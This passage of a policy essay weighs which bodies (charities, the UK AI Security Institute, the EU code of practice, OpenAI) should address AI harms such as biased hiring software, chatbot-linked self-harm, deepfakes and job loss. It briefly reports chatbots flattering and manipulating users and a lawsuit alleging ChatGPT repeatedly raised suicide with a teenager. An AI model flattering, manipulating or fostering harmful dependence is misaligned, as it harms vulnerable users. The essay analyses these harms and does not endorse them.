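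In reply, the participant imagined someone who has a plan for regulating medical AI but leaves the work to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its staff would be puzzled, because they work on national security and have no plans to work on medicine. The participant thought altruists were especially prone to this mistake. A business that sees a rival making money from lemonade may open a second stall, but a charity that sees another charity at work tends to look for something else to do. The work then goes to whichever charity arrived first, which may not be the one best at it.

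The volunteer's dilemma, a model that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, shows how this can leave a problem untouched. Suppose that n organisations could each deal with a harm. Each values the result at b, would pay a cost of c to achieve it alone, and does not know what the others will do. An organisation that acts gets b − c. One that holds back gets b, unless all the others hold back too. If each holds back with probability q, the two choices are equally attractive when

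b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

This gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so the chance that nobody acts is

qⁿ = (c/b)ⁿᐟ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

A harm is more likely to be neglected when more organisations could act on it. If acting costs a quarter of what the result is worth, the chance that nobody acts is about 6 per cent with two organisations and 21 per cent with ten.

Real organisations can communicate with each other, unlike those in the model. A group that turns down a problem could publish that decision, name the institution it thinks is responsible, and ask that institution whether it accepts the job. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when AI safety and AI ethics researchers divide the work without talking to each other, each group can spend time reinventing methods the other already has.

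### What the UK institute dropped and kept

When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave it the job of exploring everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office, would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children.

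The institute therefore kept some present-day harms in its remit, including fraud and abuse images, which already have victims. The government separated crime and national security from other social problems such as bias, which it left out of the remit.

In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias in other ways. He named its work on AI assurance, which checks that organisations adopt AI responsibly, and the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had always had (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, likewise said it had focused on security from the start. Sunak's description makes their account hard to accept entirely.

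Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, told the Independent it was unclear whether there was still a plan to deal with the harms the AI Security Institute had dropped. Goodin's account suggests asking the same question. The Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition worth a few hundred thousand pounds, could fund new ways to reduce bias but could not investigate an employer. Britain has regulators that can, but Kyle's letter did not mention them or offer them anything for the extra work.

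AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected instead to the turn towards defence, because the most advanced models have security weaknesses that could endanger a country whose armed forces rely on them.

Despite its new name, the AI Security Institute went on to study people's emotional dependence on chatbots, a harm that involves neither crime nor weapons, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. In a survey of about 2,000 people in Britain, a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4 per cent did so every day. When a companion service stopped working, some of its users posted online about anxiety and lost sleep.

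The institute also studied political persuasion, and techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises the results. Larger models were more persuasive, and the things that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. But in everyday use, talking to AI may not increase belief in misinformation any more than searching the internet does.

This work has continued in some form. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes research on how society can withstand AI's effects. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. That mission is broad enough to include emotional dependence, and it could include bias if ministers changed their minds.

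The institute also endorsed the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a set of measures from October. Later that month, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. The institute's research can show how attached people become to a chatbot, but changing the product is up to the company or a regulator.

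### The EU's four compulsory risks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to following the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most advanced models for four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, public health and society, but they have more freedom to decide which of these are serious enough to assess in full. The code's examples of these other risks include discrimination, harm to public mental health and sexual images made without consent.

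An early draft required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but by March 2025 the drafters had made this assessment optional. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected that companies would have little reason to look for risks to fundamental rights if they could choose not to.

The AI Act suggests a reason for treating these risks differently. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas even a fairly simple program can reject women unfairly. The Act covers hiring software in separate rules for high-risk uses. This division would be sensible if both sets of rules were in force, but the Commission has proposed delaying the duties on hiring software, while it has been able to enforce those on general-purpose models since August 2026.

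Chatbots that encourage self-harm also don't fit easily under the code, which describes harmful manipulation as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A chatbot that slowly isolates one teenager doesn't meet that description, though the same fault in millions of conversations might.

### OpenAI and emotional reliance

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards before release. The first version, from December 2023, covered persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons and models that act on their own, but OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025.

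The new version tracks only harms that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, such as banning the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating misuse. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and the media, objected that this approach ignored context, since persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people who know little about AI.

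That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide to their son 1,275 times and that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Only the company could have seen any such flags while he was alive.

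In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies such as psychosis to the standard safety tests for its future models. The tests already covered self-harm. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people.

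Many of those people would have felt suicidal without ChatGPT, and some may have got useful help from it, so the figure does not show that it made anyone worse. But even a small harmful effect could matter at this scale. If bad answers led to one extra death a year for every 1,000 of these users (an invented rate), 1,200 more people would die each year. Deaths in separate households could therefore add up to near the level that OpenAI's framework treats as a catastrophe.

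OpenAI's tests also show the limits of technical skill. AI researchers can simulate a thousand long conversations, but they need clinicians to say what a good reply would have been. The mental-health clinicians who judged the models' answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

A policy for catastrophes need not cover every danger, so moving persuasion out of the framework was not necessarily a mistake. Whether it was depends largely on whether the people who take over responsibility for a harm can hold back a product. OpenAI can delay a release under the framework, while a ban on political campaigning takes effect only once customers have the model. In its October announcement, OpenAI promised tests for emotional reliance but did not give a score that would stop a release.

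### Applying the tests to four harms

In the table below, "competence" refers to what AI-safety researchers can add.

| Test | Biased hiring software | Chatbots and self-harm | Deepfake abuse | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Vendors and employers, sometimes the maker of the underlying model | The company that runs the chatbot, if its answers made things worse | The person who makes the image, and companies whose tools make it easy | Employers and AI companies together, often without fault |
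| Competence | Useful for explaining how a model ranks people | High, for testing long conversations | Low for removing images, higher for safeguards | Low, apart from forecasting what AI will do |
| Failure | Serious at US federal level | Partial, because regulators lack testers | Partial, because victims' charities lack caseworkers | Partial, but AI bodies could seldom fill the gap |
| Early form | Weak link | Fairly strong link, through flattery and manipulation | Weak link, except for the control of open models | Disputed |
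| Mandate | Excluded at the UK institute, optional in the EU code | Studied at the UK institute, tested for at OpenAI | Partly covered at the UK institute, through child abuse images | Outside the EU code's four risks and OpenAI's framework |

Self-harm linked to chatbots comes closest to passing all five tests. The chatbot companies are directly connected to the harm, outside researchers have a skill that regulators lack, and a chatbot that keeps someone talking by telling them what they want to hear is a plausible small-scale version of an AI that manipulates people. Job loss does worst, although it could affect far more people. The tests measure how well a harm fits an AI body, so even an enormous problem can be another institution's responsibility.

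### Where the tests conflict

Competence and mandate conflict over bias at the UK institute. Its scientists could probably find out why a model ranks women low, but ministers have told them not to focus on bias. As civil servants, they would be spending public money without permission if they ignored that instruction, so the ministers who created the gap have the duty to fill it.

If a charity audits hiring software because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has stopped, it helps some applicants, but it also makes the commission's retreat less politically damaging to those who ordered it. Goodin's preference for repairing a failed protector suggests that the charity should help for a limited time and campaign for the commission to resume the work.

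Cause and trust can also point to different organisations. A company that caused a harm should put it right, but we have good reason not to let it assess its own work. Collins offers a way to separate paying for the work from doing it, although the proposal is meant for dividing a group's costs among its members, such as a state's citizens. Collins would first divide the cost between the sources of the duty according to their importance, then divide each part among the members according to how far that source applies to them.

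Suppose that independent tests of a companion chatbot cost £3 million, and that fault counts twice as much as ability to help when the bill is divided. The company is the only party at fault, so it pays the £2 million assigned to fault. We might split the remaining £1 million by ability, charging the company 60 per cent, the government 35 per cent and a research charity 5 per cent. The company then pays £2.6 million in total, the government £350,000 and the charity £50,000. These figures are invented, and people would argue about the weights, but the charity or the institute could run the tests while the company paid most of the bill.

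### What a research charity owes

A charity like the eight researchers' group has usually caused none of these harms, and its donors gave money for something else. Its duty arises mainly because it has rare skills and another institution has failed, so the duty should normally be small. The researchers could reasonably spend a few weeks explaining to the applicants' lawyers how the hiring software ranks people. Under the tests, they have no duty to spend a year on it, because the link to extreme AI risk is weak and their own work would suffer greatly.

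If only groups with the researchers' skills could do the audit, all of those groups would share the duty. Twelve of them could cover the same year of work by each lending eight people for a month. Somebody would have to organise this, or the volunteer's dilemma would return. An AI-safety organisation that declines the audit should at least tell the civil-rights group promptly, so the applicants do not lose months waiting for help.

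The charity has a stronger reason to work on chatbots and self-harm, because it may learn something about manipulation that serves its main purpose. It should still bring in clinicians and leave counselling to them. It has little reason to employ caseworkers for deepfake victims or to design retraining schemes.

### What a public institute owes

A public institute exists to serve citizens, so it has a closer relationship with the people AI harms than a private charity does. It may also get access to models that outsiders cannot examine. These are good reasons for it to work on chatbots and self-harm, as the UK institute has partly done, and to lend its testers to regulators that have legal powers but few technical staff.

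A government may well decide that an equality regulator, rather than its AI safety institute, should deal with hiring software, but it should name that regulator, give it enough money and check later whether the arrangement works. Goodin argues that whoever assigns a duty should also supply the means to carry it out. The institute could help without changing its focus. If its scientists find discrimination while testing a model for something else, they should pass the evidence to the regulator.

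### What a company owes

A company is usually responsible for harm its product causes. A business that sells a chatbot profits from it, can see how people use it and can change it, so it cannot pass that responsibility to a charity or remove it by editing a safety framework. It should test the chatbot for risks of self-harm and emotional reliance before release, give outsiders enough access to check the results, and delay the product if the results are bad.

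An AI body's responsibility weakens as more people stand between it and the victim. If hiring software ranks applicants in a biased way, its vendor and the employer who relied on it should answer first. A company that supplied only the underlying model should tell the vendor about known faults and help correct them. A company that runs an image generator can block requests for deepfakes that undress people, but one that publishes a model for download has to build in safeguards before release.

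Responsibility for job loss is less clear, because a company does not normally wrong workers by selling a better tool. But the company may gain a great deal when its tool replaces them, and Miller counts benefiting from a harm as a connection to it, even when nobody is to blame. That supports asking AI companies to contribute to unemployment benefits and retraining, perhaps through taxes, but not putting them in charge of either.
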